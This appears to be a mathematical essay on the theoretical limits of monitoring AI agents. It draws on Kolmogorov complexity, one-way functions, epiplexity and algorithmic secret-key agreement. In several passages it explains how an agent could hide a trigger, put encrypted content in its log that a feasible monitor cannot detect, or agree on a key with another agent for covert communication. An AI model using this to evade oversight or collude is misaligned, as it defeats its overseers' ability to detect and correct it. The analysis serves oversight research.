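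Tolerating a few errors doesn't allow the monitor to be much shorter. If a monitor gets 99 per cent of the million bits of x right, a list of its mistakes takes about 81,000 bits, and the monitor and the list together determine x. If x is incompressible, the monitor must still be about 919,000 bits long.

The bound depends on the complexity of the agent's behaviour, which can be much smaller or larger than the agent itself. One line of code can predict a billion-bit program that answers "approved" to every invoice. An agent that tosses a million coins and reports the results can be a few words of code, but predicting its report exactly takes about a million bits.

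A monitor can also be short if it receives the agent's code as an additional input. If the agent is deterministic, a fixed program can run the agent's code on z and read off x, so K(x|z, code) is at most a constant that doesn't depend on the agent's size. Such a monitor takes about as long to run as the agent, and it predicts behaviour only on the inputs it tries.

### Judging an output

Suppose an agent pays a million invoices and writes a ledger of the amounts owed and paid, with a complexity of many millions of bits. In the programming language Python, the following expression is true exactly when no payment exceeds the amount owed:

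`all(paid <= owed for owed, paid in ledger)`

This monitor is 42 characters long, or 336 bits, and it works for ledgers of any length and complexity. The prediction bound puts no useful limit on it, because the monitor receives the ledger as input and outputs a single bit.

A monitor's minimum length depends on the policy it enforces, not on the agent it watches. It is the length of the shortest program that decides whether an output complies with the policy. Suppose the policy bans payments to a million accounts picked at random from 2^64 possible account numbers. Describing the list takes about 45 million bits, so no monitor that enforces the ban exactly can be much shorter, even if the agent is ten lines long. A ban on "harmful" text may also need a long monitor because people's idea of harm is complicated.

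A short judge can also check work that it could not practically produce. A proof checker goes through a proof line by line and accepts a line if it is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few rules. One rule allows the line "B" after the lines "A" and "if A then B". A set theory checker of roughly 25,000 bits can verify proofs billions of lines long.

In principle, this checker could also find the proofs, by the same exhaustive search used in the proof of Chaitin's theorem. However long the proof it finds, the proof's complexity given the theorem is little more than 25,000 bits. But reaching a 10,000-bit proof could take about 2^10,000 attempts, so the obstacle is time. By contrast, unlimited time would not help a short monitor predict an incompressible ledger.

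### When a judge has to predict

Some policies leave an agent so little choice that a judge could double as a predictor. Suppose a monitor of m bits accepts 2^s of the n-bit outputs on input z. Anyone who has the monitor can list the accepted outputs and pick out a particular one, x, by its position in the list, which takes s bits. So K(x|z) is at most m + s, up to a logarithmic term, which gives

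m ≥ K(x|z) − s − O(log n).

If the policy accepts one output in a thousand, s is about n − 10, and the bound is too weak to matter. If it accepts only one output, s is zero, and the judge must be about as long as a predictor.

Suppose a firm stores an incompressible million-bit file with an agent and deletes its own copy. A monitor that can tell with certainty whether the agent has returned the right file must contain about a million bits. Engineers avoid this by keeping only a 256-bit hash of the file and comparing it with the hash of whatever the agent returns. About 2^(n−256) files of n bits have the right hash, so s is n − 256 and the bound falls to about 256 bits. All but one of the files this monitor would accept are wrong, but nobody knows a feasible way to find a wrong one.

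A judge that has to give its verdict before the behaviour exists must also predict that behaviour. Suppose a monitor sees only the reference field and must warn whenever the invoice program is about to overpay. Its verdicts on all possible reference numbers reveal the trigger, so the monitor must contain about 64 bits of information about it. With 10,000 random triggers, it would need more than half a million bits. A filter that checks each payment before release needs none of this information.

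However large the agent, a small monitor can thus check that its payments stay within a limit, that its timetable has no double bookings or that its proof is valid. A monitor may need to be large to forecast an agent's exact actions without its code, or to flag every departure from what an honest agent would have written. The last task differs from ordinary checking because it accepts only one output for each input. Requiring a prisoner's letter to be exactly the one an honest prisoner would have written makes s zero, while requiring only that it contain no threats leaves s large.

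### Ruffini's algorithmic regulator

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) restates the good regulator theorem using Kolmogorov complexity. A world W and a regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps, with no noise or other input from outside. The world produces a readout of N bits, such as the temperature record of a room with a thermostat. Let a be the complexity of the readout with the regulator on, and b its complexity when zeros replace the regulator's signals. R is a good regulator if the gap Δ = b − a is positive.

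Ruffini then asks which pairs (W, R) could have produced an observed readout x, using a prior that gives a program p a weight of 2^(−|p|), so that each extra bit halves its probability. His main theorem is that

P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^(I(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant and I(W:R) is the algorithmic mutual information between world and regulator.

In the proof, a pair that produces x has a probability of about 2^(a − K(W,R)) given x, because the weights of all programs for x add up to 2^(−a), to within a constant factor. By definition, K(W,R) = K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R). K(W) is at least b, up to a constant, because running W with the regulator off prints a string of complexity b. K(R) can't be negative, so the exponent is at most a − b + I(W:R). If Δ is 1,000 and a pair shares only 100 bits, its probability is at most C · 2^(−900).

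Ruffini then concludes that pairs with little shared information are also improbable as a group, meaning that the probability of I(W:R) ≤ Δ − k shrinks like 2^(−k). The journal version, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), repeats the argument. But bounding the probability of each pair doesn't bound their total probability, because there can be very many pairs, as there are here.

For each n-bit string y, with n = N, let W_y be a world that prints y if the regulator sends 0 and prints only zeros if it sends 1. Let R always send 1. This R is so short that it can share almost no information with any world, yet for most y the gap is close to n. Each pair of R and W_y has a weight of about 2^(−n), but there are 2^n such pairs, so their combined share of the probability stays fixed however large n is. A regulator can therefore turn off a complicated machine without containing a model of it. Ruffini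 gives similar individual examples in an appendix and accepts that one pair of on and off runs can't prove that R and W share information.

The gap is also hard to measure. Ruffini suggests estimating a and b with ordinary compressors, but these give only upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds may be larger or smaller than the true gap. If a world prints a million binary digits of π when the regulator is off and zeros when it is on, the estimated gap will be about a million bits, while the true gap is at most the length of a short program for π.

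To apply the theorem to oversight, let W be the agent together with its surroundings, and R the monitor. A monitor that passes a correct million-bit ledger unchanged has a gap of zero, so it doesn't count as a good regulator. A monitor that replaces every ledger with a blank page has a gap of nearly a million bits if the ledgers are incompressible.

The gap Δ is no better as a test for a concealed goal. Suppose two invoice programs pay every invoice correctly for N steps, and one of them contains a trigger that never occurs during those steps. Whether a given monitor is on or off, the two programs produce the same readouts, so Δ is the same for both.

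## Patterns that exist but cannot be found in feasible time

The auditor can't prove that her million-bit log has no short description. Suppose it has one, a program of about 10,000 bits that prints the entire log in a few milliseconds. If the standard assumptions of cryptography are right, she could still run every practical test and find no pattern. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure this difficulty, because it doesn't account for computing time.

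### Complexity with a time limit

For a string x of n bits and a time limit t(n), such as n² steps, the time-bounded complexity is

K^t(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x within t(n) steps }.

Raising the time limit t never increases K^t(x), which falls to K(x) as t grows. A program that contains x and prints it has n + c bits for some constant c, so K^t(x) is at most n + c.

Unlike K, K^t can be computed by running every program of up to n + c bits for t(n) steps and taking the length of the shortest one that prints x. But even a 100-bit string has more than 10^30 candidate programs. Liu and Pass (2020) recount in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that Soviet researchers were already studying the problem in the 1960s as one that might require brute-force search. Theorists count an algorithm as feasible if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³,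 and they usually allow it to make random choices.

### A million bits from a 256-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator G is a fast program that stretches a random seed s of k bits into a longer string G(s), which no feasible algorithm can tell from coin tosses. To be exact, let u be a string of coin tosses as long as G(s). For every feasible test D that answers 0 or 1, the difference

| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] |

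must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every c as k grows.

Finzi and colleagues note that the numerical library JAX makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A cipher with a 256-bit key and 128-bit blocks would fill the auditor's log in 7,813 blocks. If the cipher's code takes 10,000 bits, K^t of the log is at most about 10,256 bits, of which only the 256-bit key differs from one such log to the next.

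A compressor won't help the auditor tell generated logs from random ones. By the counting bound, it shortens fewer than one random log in a thousand by more than ten bits. If it shortened even one generated log in a hundred by that much, checking for such compression would be a feasible test that separates the generator from coin tosses, and by definition no such test exists. Counting zeros, searching for repeats, using neural networks and any feasible method invented later would fail for the same reason. She could try all 2^256 seeds, but at a billion billion a second this would take more than 10^51 years.

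Yet anyone who knows the seed can convince her in milliseconds by running the generator and comparing its output with the log. The NIST curve seeds were a far easier case because an ordinary computer can try every clock reading from the two relevant years.

So even a low K^t can be invisible to a monitor. The limit t applies to the program that prints the string, not to the search for that program. (The definition of a generator also concerns what happens as seeds get longer. For one particular cipher with a 256-bit key, the evidence is that people have attacked it for years and failed.)

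### Measuring K^t and breaking codes

Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A function f is one-way if it is feasible to compute, but every feasible algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x). Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. Private-key encryption and digital signatures are also possible if and only if one-way functions exist.

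Liu and Pass found that the existence of these functions is equivalent to a statement about Kolmogorov complexity. For every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1+ε)n, with ε > 0:

One-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average.

"Mildly hard on average" means there is a polynomial p such that, for all large enough n, every feasible algorithm gets K^t(x) wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. The fraction can be small because a rough guess is easy. For million-bit strings, an algorithm that always answers "n" is correct to within about 20 bits on all but one in a million. Liu and Pass show that an algorithm that did only slightly better than this guess would be enough to break every one-way function.

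Because running a program is easier than finding one, the hardness of K^t can be used to build a one-way function. The function f takes a number ℓ and a string of n + c bits, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Inverting f on (ℓ, z) means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints z within t(n) steps. With a reliable inverter, one could therefore compute K^t(z) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inverter finds a program.

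An inverter only has to work on typical outputs of f, so it could still fail on many strings z drawn by coin tosses. Let w = K^t(z). The function picks ℓ = w with probability 1/(n+c), and then picks a w-bit program for z with probability at least 2^(−w), which is at least 2^(−n−c). Coin tosses produce z with probability 2^(−n), which is at most 2^c(n+c) times the probability that f produces (w, z). If the inverter fails on a fraction δ of f's outputs, the method for K^t therefore fails on at most a fraction 2^c(n+c)δ of all strings. For c = 10 and n = 1,000,000, the factor 2^c(n+c) is about a billion, but it grows only in proportion to n, which is slow enough for the proof. So if K^t is mildly hard to compute, every inverter fails on a noticeable share of outputs. A standard construction by Andrew Yao turns such a weakly one-way function into a fully one-way one.

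The proof in the other direction starts from a generator. Its outputs have low K^t and sequences of coin tosses almost never do, so an algorithm that computed K^t correctly for every string would distinguish the generator's outputs from coin tosses. But the theorem also has to cover algorithms that are sometimes wrong. The auditor's generator has only 2^256 possible outputs, so an algorithm could be wrong about all of them and still be correct on almost all million-bit strings.

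Liu and Pass therefore build a generator that stretches its seed by only d log₂ n bits, for a constant d, and loses hardly any of the seed's randomness. If no two seeds gave the same output, one string in n^d would be an output. An algorithm that errs on fewer than one string in n^(d+1) would then be wrong about at most one output in n, so it could distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings. When f is one-to-one and maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings, the generator can simply output f(s), followed by a few bits computed from the seed s that nobody can feasibly predict from f(s). No randomness is lost, because f(s) determines s.

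Putting the two directions together, the function that runs programs is weakly one-way if any one-way function exists at all.

Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, counts the theorem among several such results that are "mathematical relationships, not merely analogies". The theorem applies directly to monitors that are feasible algorithms, but only as strings get longer, and it does not quantify the difficulty of a single million-bit log.

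### From typical strings to the hardest ones

It would be better to assume only that K^t is hard to compute for some strings, rather than for a noticeable share of all strings. The classic problem is to decide whether a string x of length n is structured, with K^t₁(x) ≤ n − 2, or random, with K^t₂(x) ≥ n − 1, where t₂ is a looser time limit than t₁. This problem is hard in the worst case if every feasible algorithm gets at least one string wrong at each large length.

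Liu and Pass (2025), in *Hardness Along the Boundary*, come close to basing one-way functions on this. They consider only strings that are random or nearly random, with K^t₂(x) above n − log n. For a million-bit string, the algorithm has to distinguish a complexity of at least 999,999 from one between about 999,980 and 999,999. If a rather strong conjecture about replacing coin tosses with deterministic computation is true, one-way functions exist if and only if this boundary problem is hard in the worst case.

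In a follow-up, *One-way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass assume only the most standard conjecture of this type. They need no conjecture if the programs that describe x may themselves use random bits.

The boundary helps because the 2020 method is always right near it and fails only on strings with more structure. A fast sampler can produce every string that the method gets wrong, each at least n^c times as often as coin tosses would. Any string that a fast procedure produces so often has a fast description of about n − c log n bits, which puts it outside the boundary region.

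Researchers don't yet know whether worst-case hardness of the classic problem is enough to imply that one-way functions exist. If it is, and if someone also proves that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check), the existence of one-way functions would follow from little more than P ≠ NP.

*Cryptographic Implications of Worst-Case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu, Mazor and Pass, 2026) starts from a version of the problem with a gap between the structured and the random strings. With further assumptions, the worst-case hardness of this version yields a "conditional" pseudorandom generator, whose outputs pass for random when the seeds come from some distribution. But there may be no feasible way to pick seeds from that distribution, and the paper doesn't list one-way functions among the consequences.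 So the auditor could face patterns that she can't detect and that nobody could have planted on purpose, since planting them takes a stronger assumption.

Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, explain why K^t keeps appearing in such proofs. If every problem in a certain class larger than NP is easy on average, it is an open question whether they must all be easy in the worst case. The paper proves that this question is equivalent to one about estimating time-bounded complexity, and that one broad family of standard techniques can't settle it.

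### Present but hidden

Let f be a one-way function that maps n-bit strings one-to-one onto n-bit strings. Pick x at random and let y = f(x).

With unlimited time, a short program can compute either string from the other. K(y|x) is a constant because the program only has to compute f. K(x|y) is also a constant because the program can try all 2^n candidates until f maps one of them to y. So x and y share all n bits of their information.

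With a time limit, K^t(y|x) is still a constant, but K^t(x|y) isn't. If a fast program of m bits turned y into x, one could invert f by running every program of up to m bits on y and checking whether f maps any of the outputs to y. That takes about 2^(m+1) runs. If inverting f takes at least 2^100 runs, then no program shorter than about 99 bits gets from y to x within the time limit.

This breaks the symmetry of information. The pair (x, y) has a time-bounded complexity of about n, since x is random and y follows quickly from it. The complexity of y alone is also about n, because f is one-to-one, which makes y as random as x. Symmetry would then give K^t(x|y) ≈ n − n = 0, up to a logarithmic term, and one could invert f by trying a polynomial number of programs. Luc Longpré and Osamu Watanabe proved in the 1990s that time-bounded symmetry fails if one-way functions exist.

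Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023), in *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information*, proved the converse, so that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded symmetry fails on average. They use pK^t, a version of K^t in which programs can consult a random string that everyone shares. If one-way functions don't exist, then for any feasible way of sampling pairs (x, y), and for a large enough polynomial limit t,

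pK^t(x,y) ≥ pK^t(x|y) + pK^t(y) − log t(n)

for all but a small fraction of the pairs. (The exact statement concerns functions that are one-way at infinitely many input lengths.)

Without one-way functions, it would be feasible to invert a sampler. Given y, one could find coin tosses that make the sampler produce y, and so generate the strings x that accompany y with the right probabilities. A string x that accompanies y one time in a thousand would then have a fast description given y of about ten bits, plus a logarithmic term. Fast descriptions would be about as short as the probabilities allow. Because P(x,y) = P(y) · P(x|y), the description length of the pair would be about that of y plus that of x given y, as symmetry of information requires.

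Another of their theorems shows that if no function is one-way against attackers who may use slightly more than polynomial time, then an algorithm with that much time can find a description whose length is close to K for most strings that a feasible process generates. So if agents are feasible processes, one-way functions are the only reason a monitor with that much time would typically miss much of the structure in their records.

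One-way functions give "present but hidden" an exact meaning. If f is one-way and y = f(x) determines x, then y contains complete information about x, but no feasible algorithm can recover x from y. Suppose an agent writes f(x) in its log, where x is a random 1,000-bit password. An auditor with the log has complete information about the password but can't read it. If x were instead one of 10,000 likely instructions, she could find it by applying f to each and comparing the results with the log. A one-way function may also reveal part of its input (one that copies the first half of x into y can still be one-way), so encryption and steganography use stronger tools built from such functions.

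### Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist

If P = NP, there are no one-way functions. For an easily computed function f and an output y, the question of whether f maps some input beginning with 0 to y is in NP, because a proposed input can be checked quickly. If P = NP, a feasible algorithm can answer this question, and asking a similar question for each further bit recovers a complete input that f maps to y. A proof that one-way functions exist would therefore also prove P ≠ NP.

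No one knows whether P ≠ NP would imply that one-way functions exist. P ≠ NP would show only that some problems in NP have hard cases, while cryptographers have to generate hard cases together with their solutions.

Both questions were open in early December 2026. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that there are no good approaches to P versus NP and that he doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime. After a run of AI-generated proofs, Scott Aaronson now thinks a proof of P ≠ NP is near. One reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

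Another recent result is a reason for caution about assuming hardness. Many complexity theorists had relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in NP, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October, with an algorithm whose exponent is only slightly smaller than n. That running time is far from polynomial, so one-way functions could still exist.

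*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that AI systems had not publicly broken any widely used encryption by 28 November, though Aaronson told his readers he was "virtually certain" that AI companies have unpublished results in cryptography. The auditor's inability to find such patterns thus depends on an unproved assumption, but the security of bank transfers depends on the same assumption.

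### What counts as structure

Lists of coin tosses have the highest K and K^t, but they are not highly structured. Two measures from the 1980s are meant to separate structure from noise.

Sophistication splits the description of x into a set S to which x belongs and the position of x within S. It is the complexity of the simplest set in which x is a typical member:

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c }.

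Suppose a million-bit log records each of 500,000 coin tosses twice. One line of code can describe the set of all strings with doubled bits, but specifying the log within that set takes about 500,000 bits. The log therefore has very low sophistication and about 500,000 bits of noise.

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures how long a nearly shortest program takes to print a string x. In one common version, it is the smallest number of steps t for which K^t(x) ≤ K(x) + c. A string of zeros is shallow, and so is a typical list of coin tosses, because "print this list" is fast and close to the shortest program. A table of the best move in every chess endgame with seven pieces is probably deep, since the known short programs for it have to work through an enormous number of positions.

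Much of this structure disappears when computing time is unlimited. The set of all 2^256 possible outputs of the log's generator can be described in about 10,000 bits, and the seed gives the log's position in that set. By the measure of sophistication, the log is therefore a simple rule plus 256 bits of noise, while the auditor sees a million bits of noise.

Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its weights take up megabytes and contain a great deal of strategy, but the rules of chess and the training procedure are short, and someone with unlimited time could recompute the strategy from them. Strings of high sophistication exist, but Chaitin's theorem prevents anyone from proving that a particular string has a sophistication much above L, because high sophistication requires high K. The time needed to compute such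 strings from their best descriptions also grows faster than any computable function.

Logical depth makes no difference either to an observer with unlimited time, who can wait as long as a program takes to run. Computational depth, a related quantity in the work on one-way functions, is K^t(x) − K(x), which falls to zero as t grows. Depth also doesn't capture the auditor's problem, which is that finding the program that generated her log takes too long. The log itself is shallow, because that program runs in milliseconds.

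### Epiplexity

In January 2026 Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of structure for observers with limited time, which they call epiplexity. Let X be a random source of n-bit data and T a time limit. A model is a program P that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any given string and also generate strings with those probabilities. Let P* be the model that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

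the length of the model plus the average number of bits it takes to encode the data with the model's help. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average length of the encoded data under P*.

For coin tosses, S_T is a small constant and H_T is n. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom strings look almost the same as coin tosses to a polynomial-time observer, with close to n bits of entropy and hardly any structure. This matches what the auditor sees, unlike the Shannon entropy of 256 bits or the low K^t. Epiplexity, like entropy, is a property of a source and not of a single string, so one model has to serve all seeds. Building a particular seed into the model therefore doesn't help, as it would with K^t.

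Nobody can search all programs, so the estimates use neural networks. The method that needs less compute trains a network on the data and adds up how far the loss at each step exceeds the final loss. If the loss falls slowly by a large amount, the network has learned a lot of structure. If the loss never falls, as with noise, or falls at once, as with a trivial pattern, there is little structure to learn.

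This method is a heuristic, partly because its justification relies on the symmetry of information, which can fail under a time limit. A more rigorous method trains a "student" network on data generated by a "teacher" network. The bits needed to specify that data amount to a program for the student, and the program's running time is known. The rigorous method usually takes two to ten times as long as the heuristic. The heuristic's estimates are typically several times higher, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

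In some of their experiments, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are 0 or 1 and change in steps according to a rule based on their neighbours. The task was to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, with 100 million tokens of data for each rule. Rule 15 is periodic, and the models learned it quickly, so its data had little entropy or epiplexity. They made no progress on rule 30, so its data counted as pure noise. Rule 54 produced a mixture of noise and structure, and the loss kept falling as the models learned more of the structure.

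They also ran rule 30 for eight steps as a stand-in for a one-way function. Models that predicted the final row from the starting row reached the theoretical minimum loss, while models that worked backwards stayed above it. In another test, with 32 cells and four steps, they hid h cells of the starting row. The loss eventually fell to h bits, the best possible, but the computation required grew exponentially with h.

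In chess, models trained to predict the moves from the final position had higher losses than models given the moves first, but they learned more structure. They later did as well on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. In a comparison of natural data using models of up to 160 million parameters, text had the highest epiplexity and small images had the lowest. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images counted as random.

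More computation doesn't always reveal more structure. In another test with rule 54, the estimate of structure first rose with the compute budget, as models learned the recurring shapes and their collisions. Above a certain budget it dropped abruptly, probably because a model then had enough computation to simulate the rule step by step, which takes less code than describing the shapes and collisions.

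Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as log n, which is on the order of 20 bits for a million bits of data. The much larger values measured for text are supported only by experiments with neural networks.

### Measuring structure in an agent's behaviour

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "epiplexity" for the amount of information that an agent's internal state holds about its environment. For monitoring the agent's actions, the natural quantity is instead the conditional epiplexity S_T(X|Z), the length of the best model that predicts the actions X from the inputs Z within the monitor's time limit.

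To estimate it, the auditor would need many runs of the agent, with inputs from a fixed distribution, because a single log doesn't define a source. She would have to choose T to match her computing budget and train a series of models. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method of estimation naturally gives a signal for each batch of data that takes little computation, so this would suit a laboratory study rather than live monitoring. She would also need the same measurements for an agent she trusts, since a high value shows only that there is much to learn, not that any of it is sinister. The two methods differ so much that a few hundred extra bits of structure would fall within the error.

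Some hidden structure would not show up even in perfect estimates. Including the 64-bit trigger in a model of the invoice program makes the model at least 64 bits longer. Over a million invoices with random reference numbers, the longer model saves far less than a billionth of a bit on average, so P* does not include the trigger.

Encrypted content is also hard to detect. Suppose one agent fills a log field with real sensor noise, and another fills it with pseudorandom ciphertext under a key that changes with every run. A monitor limited to polynomial time would measure practically the same epiplexity and entropy for both.

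## Shared information, secret keys and covert coordination

An agent that encrypts part of its log for another agent needs a key that both of them have and the monitor doesn't. Two agents who never agreed on a key in private can sometimes create one in public from data they already hold. The longest such key is about as long as the algorithmic mutual information I(x:y) between their data, x and y.

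### A key from a line and a point

Romashchenko and Zimand use the standard example, which is set in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. If the field has 2^100 elements, each element takes 100 bits to write down. Alice holds a random line v = au + b, given by the two elements a and b. Bob holds a random point (c, d) on that line, so d = ac + b. Each has 200 bits of information, but together they have only 300, because anyone who knows the line can work out d from c. So I(x:y) = 200 + 200 − 300 = 100.

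Alice announces the slope a, which takes 100 bits. Bob computes b = d − ac, so both now know b. An eavesdropper has seen only a, and every value of b is still equally likely, so b is a 100-bit secret key.

The same calculation works modulo 7, using the numbers 0 to 6. Suppose Alice's line is v = 3u + 5 and Bob's point is (2, 4), which is on the line because 3·2 + 5 = 11, or 4 modulo 7. Alice announces the slope, 3, and Bob computes the intercept as 4 − 3·2 = −2, which is 5 modulo 7.

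### Mutual information as the length of a key

Romashchenko and Zimand proved that the geometry isn't essential. Let Alice hold any n-bit string x and Bob any n-bit string y. They exchange messages that everyone can read, and each may also toss coins in private. At the end both compute the same string z. It counts as a secret key if K(z|t) is almost as large as the length of z, where t is the full transcript of their messages. The theorem has two parts:

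There is a protocol that, with high probability, gives Alice and Bob a secret key of length I(x:y) − O(log n). No protocol gives them one longer than I(x:y) + O(log n).

In the general protocol, Alice sends a random fingerprint of x that is about K(x|y) bits long. Each bit of the fingerprint can be, for instance, the parity of a randomly chosen set of bits of x. Bob runs all programs of up to K(x|y) bits on y, in parallel, until one outputs a string with the same fingerprint. That string is almost certainly x. Both then compute a second fingerprint of x, I(x:y) bits long, and use it as the key. The eavesdropper has learned roughly K(x|y) of the K(x) bits of information in x, so she is still missing K(x) − K(x|y) = I(x:y) bits.

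To see why no key can be longer, suppose first that Alice and Bob send no messages. Every string z satisfies

K(z) ≤ K(z|x) + K(z|y) + I(x:y), up to a logarithmic error.

If Alice can compute z from x and Bob can compute it from y, the first two terms are close to zero, so K(z) is at most about I(x:y). Now let Alice send a message m that she computes from x. Write I(x:y|m) for the information that x and y share when m is already known. Then

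I(x:y) = I(m:y) + I(x:y|m), up to a logarithmic error,

and since I(m:y) can't be noticeably negative, I(x:y|m) is no larger than I(x:y). The same holds for each later message, whoever sends it. In a long conversation the logarithmic errors would add up, so Romashchenko and Zimand prove the general case by treating the transcript as a single object.

This argument assumes that every message comes from someone who knows only one side's data. Suppose Alice has x and Bob has y, two independent n-bit strings, so that I(x:y) is about zero. If a third program that sees both strings publishes their bitwise difference, x XOR y, Bob can compute x. The eavesdropper learns nothing about x itself, so x is an n-bit secret key. A coordinating program that reads two agents' private data could therefore give them a secret key through a public message. If Alice and Bob instead exchange s bits privately, the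 longest possible key grows by at most s bits.

### What the theorem assumes

Alice and Bob must be given K(x), K(y) and K(x,y), which Romashchenko and Zimand call the complexity profile. These numbers take only a logarithmic number of bits to write down, but no program can compute them. Gürpınar and Romashchenko (2020) argue in *Communication Complexity of the Secret Key Agreement in Algorithmic Information Theory* that this help is unavoidable, because a protocol that found a key of length I(x:y) without it would compute an uncomputable quantity. Approximate values are enough, though the key gets shorter by roughly the size of the error.

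The general protocol is also impractically slow, because Bob has to search through all programs of up to K(x|y) bits. Fast protocols exist for some kinds of data, such as the line and the point, or two strings that differ in at most a known fraction of their positions. For most pairs of million-bit strings that differ in up to 11 per cent of positions, I(x:y) is about 500,000 bits, and Alice and Bob can agree on a key of nearly that length in polynomial time. Two agents that record the same physical noise through slightly different sensors would hold data of this kind.

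*Secret key agreement from correlated data, with no prior information* (Zimand, 2019) removes the need to know the profile. Alice sends her fingerprint one bit at a time, and after each bit Bob replies whether he has found a match, so they stop at the right length without knowing it in advance. However, the key is secret only from an eavesdropper with limited memory, and Alice and Bob need more memory than the eavesdropper has. Zimand doesn't present this as practical cryptography. But agents are more likely to have more memory than their monitor than the reverse, so the memory requirement is less reassuring for an auditor than it would be for a spy agency.

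### How much the agents have to say

The Romashchenko–Zimand protocol takes about min(K(x|y), K(y|x)) bits of communication, which is 100 bits for the line and the point. Gürpınar and Romashchenko proved that for some data, no protocol for agents with private coins can manage with less. Their proof uses lines and points over large fields. With a field of 2^n elements, the agents can agree on a key of about n bits by exchanging about n bits. If they send noticeably less than n bits, the longest key they can get falls to O(log n). For n = 1,000,000, an auditor who capped the conversation at 990,000 bits would reduce the key from about a million bits to something on the order of 20.

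The drop is so sharp because lines and points are very evenly mixed. Caillat-Grenier and Romashchenko (2023), in *Spectral approach to the communication complexity of multi-party key agreement*, describe how, for data of this type, a short enough message computed by one side from its own data carries practically no information about the other side's data, even though the two are closely correlated. For example, half the bits of Alice's slope carry practically no information about Bob's point.

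For some other pairs, the key shrinks gradually as Alice and Bob communicate less. If x and y are strings that differ in a few positions, Alice and Bob can pick a tenth of the positions at random and run the protocol on those alone, which gives a tenth of the key for a tenth of the communication. Gürpınar and Romashchenko confirm this gradual decrease for such pairs, even though these pairs can have the same complexity profile as a line and a point.

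Capping how much each agent can send can also limit the key they agree on. Caillat-Grenier, Romashchenko and Zyavgarov (2024), in *Common information in well-mixing graphs and applications to information-theoretic cryptography*, show that for a key of full length, either the holder of the line or the holder of the point has to send about n bits, and the two can't divide those bits between them. Romashchenko (2025), in *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings*, found that for shorter keys the limit depends on the field. If the field has 2^100 elements, it contains a smaller field with 2^50, and two agents who send 50 bits each can agree on a key of about 50 bits. If the number of elements is instead a prime close to 2^100, they can't reach 43 bits, up to logarithmic terms. An auditor who knew only K(x), K(y) and K(x,y) could not tell which of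 these limits applied.

### Shared information that nobody can extract in silence

If Alice has a string x and Bob has a string y with the same first half, they can use that half as a key without communicating. The line and the point also share 100 bits, but Alice and Bob can't use those bits as a key unless they communicate.

Suppose Alice had a rule that assigned a string to each line, Bob had a rule that assigned a string to each point, and the two strings matched whenever the point was on the line. Any two points with different first coordinates lie on a common line, so Bob's rule would give them the same string. Two points with the same first coordinate can each be joined by a line to the same third point, so they would also get the same string. Bob's rule would therefore give every point the same string, so the string would not be secret.

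Peter Gács and János Körner showed in 1973 that the information two sources have in common, in the sense that either side can extract it alone, can be far smaller than their mutual information. Andrei Muchnik later proved a version for individual strings. For a typical line x and a point y on it, Caillat-Grenier and colleagues quote the bound

K(w) ≤ 2K(w|x) + 2K(w|y), up to a logarithmic error,

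for every string w. Even if Alice and Bob each received 10 bits of advice on how to compute w, its complexity could be at most about 40 bits.

So a large I(x:y) is a reason for concern when agents can communicate, even if only in public, but it doesn't show that they could coordinate on a secret without communicating.

### Two copies of one model

With a secret key of k bits, Alice can use a one-time pad to send Bob k bits of text that the auditor can't read with any amount of computing. The theorem guarantees that the agents can't have a long key of this kind if they share little information and the auditor reads every message. This is one of the few limits on collusion that hold for agents of any intelligence.

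However, agents often share a lot of information. Suppose Alice and Bob are two copies of one model with weights w. Their data are then x = (w, a) and y = (w, b), where a and b are everything else each copy has, such as its instructions and the documents it has read. Their mutual information I(x:y) is at least about K(w), which could be billions of bits. But they can't use w as a secret key, because the auditor also has the weights. As Caillat-Grenier and Romashchenko stress, the theorem requires data that the eavesdropper can't access.

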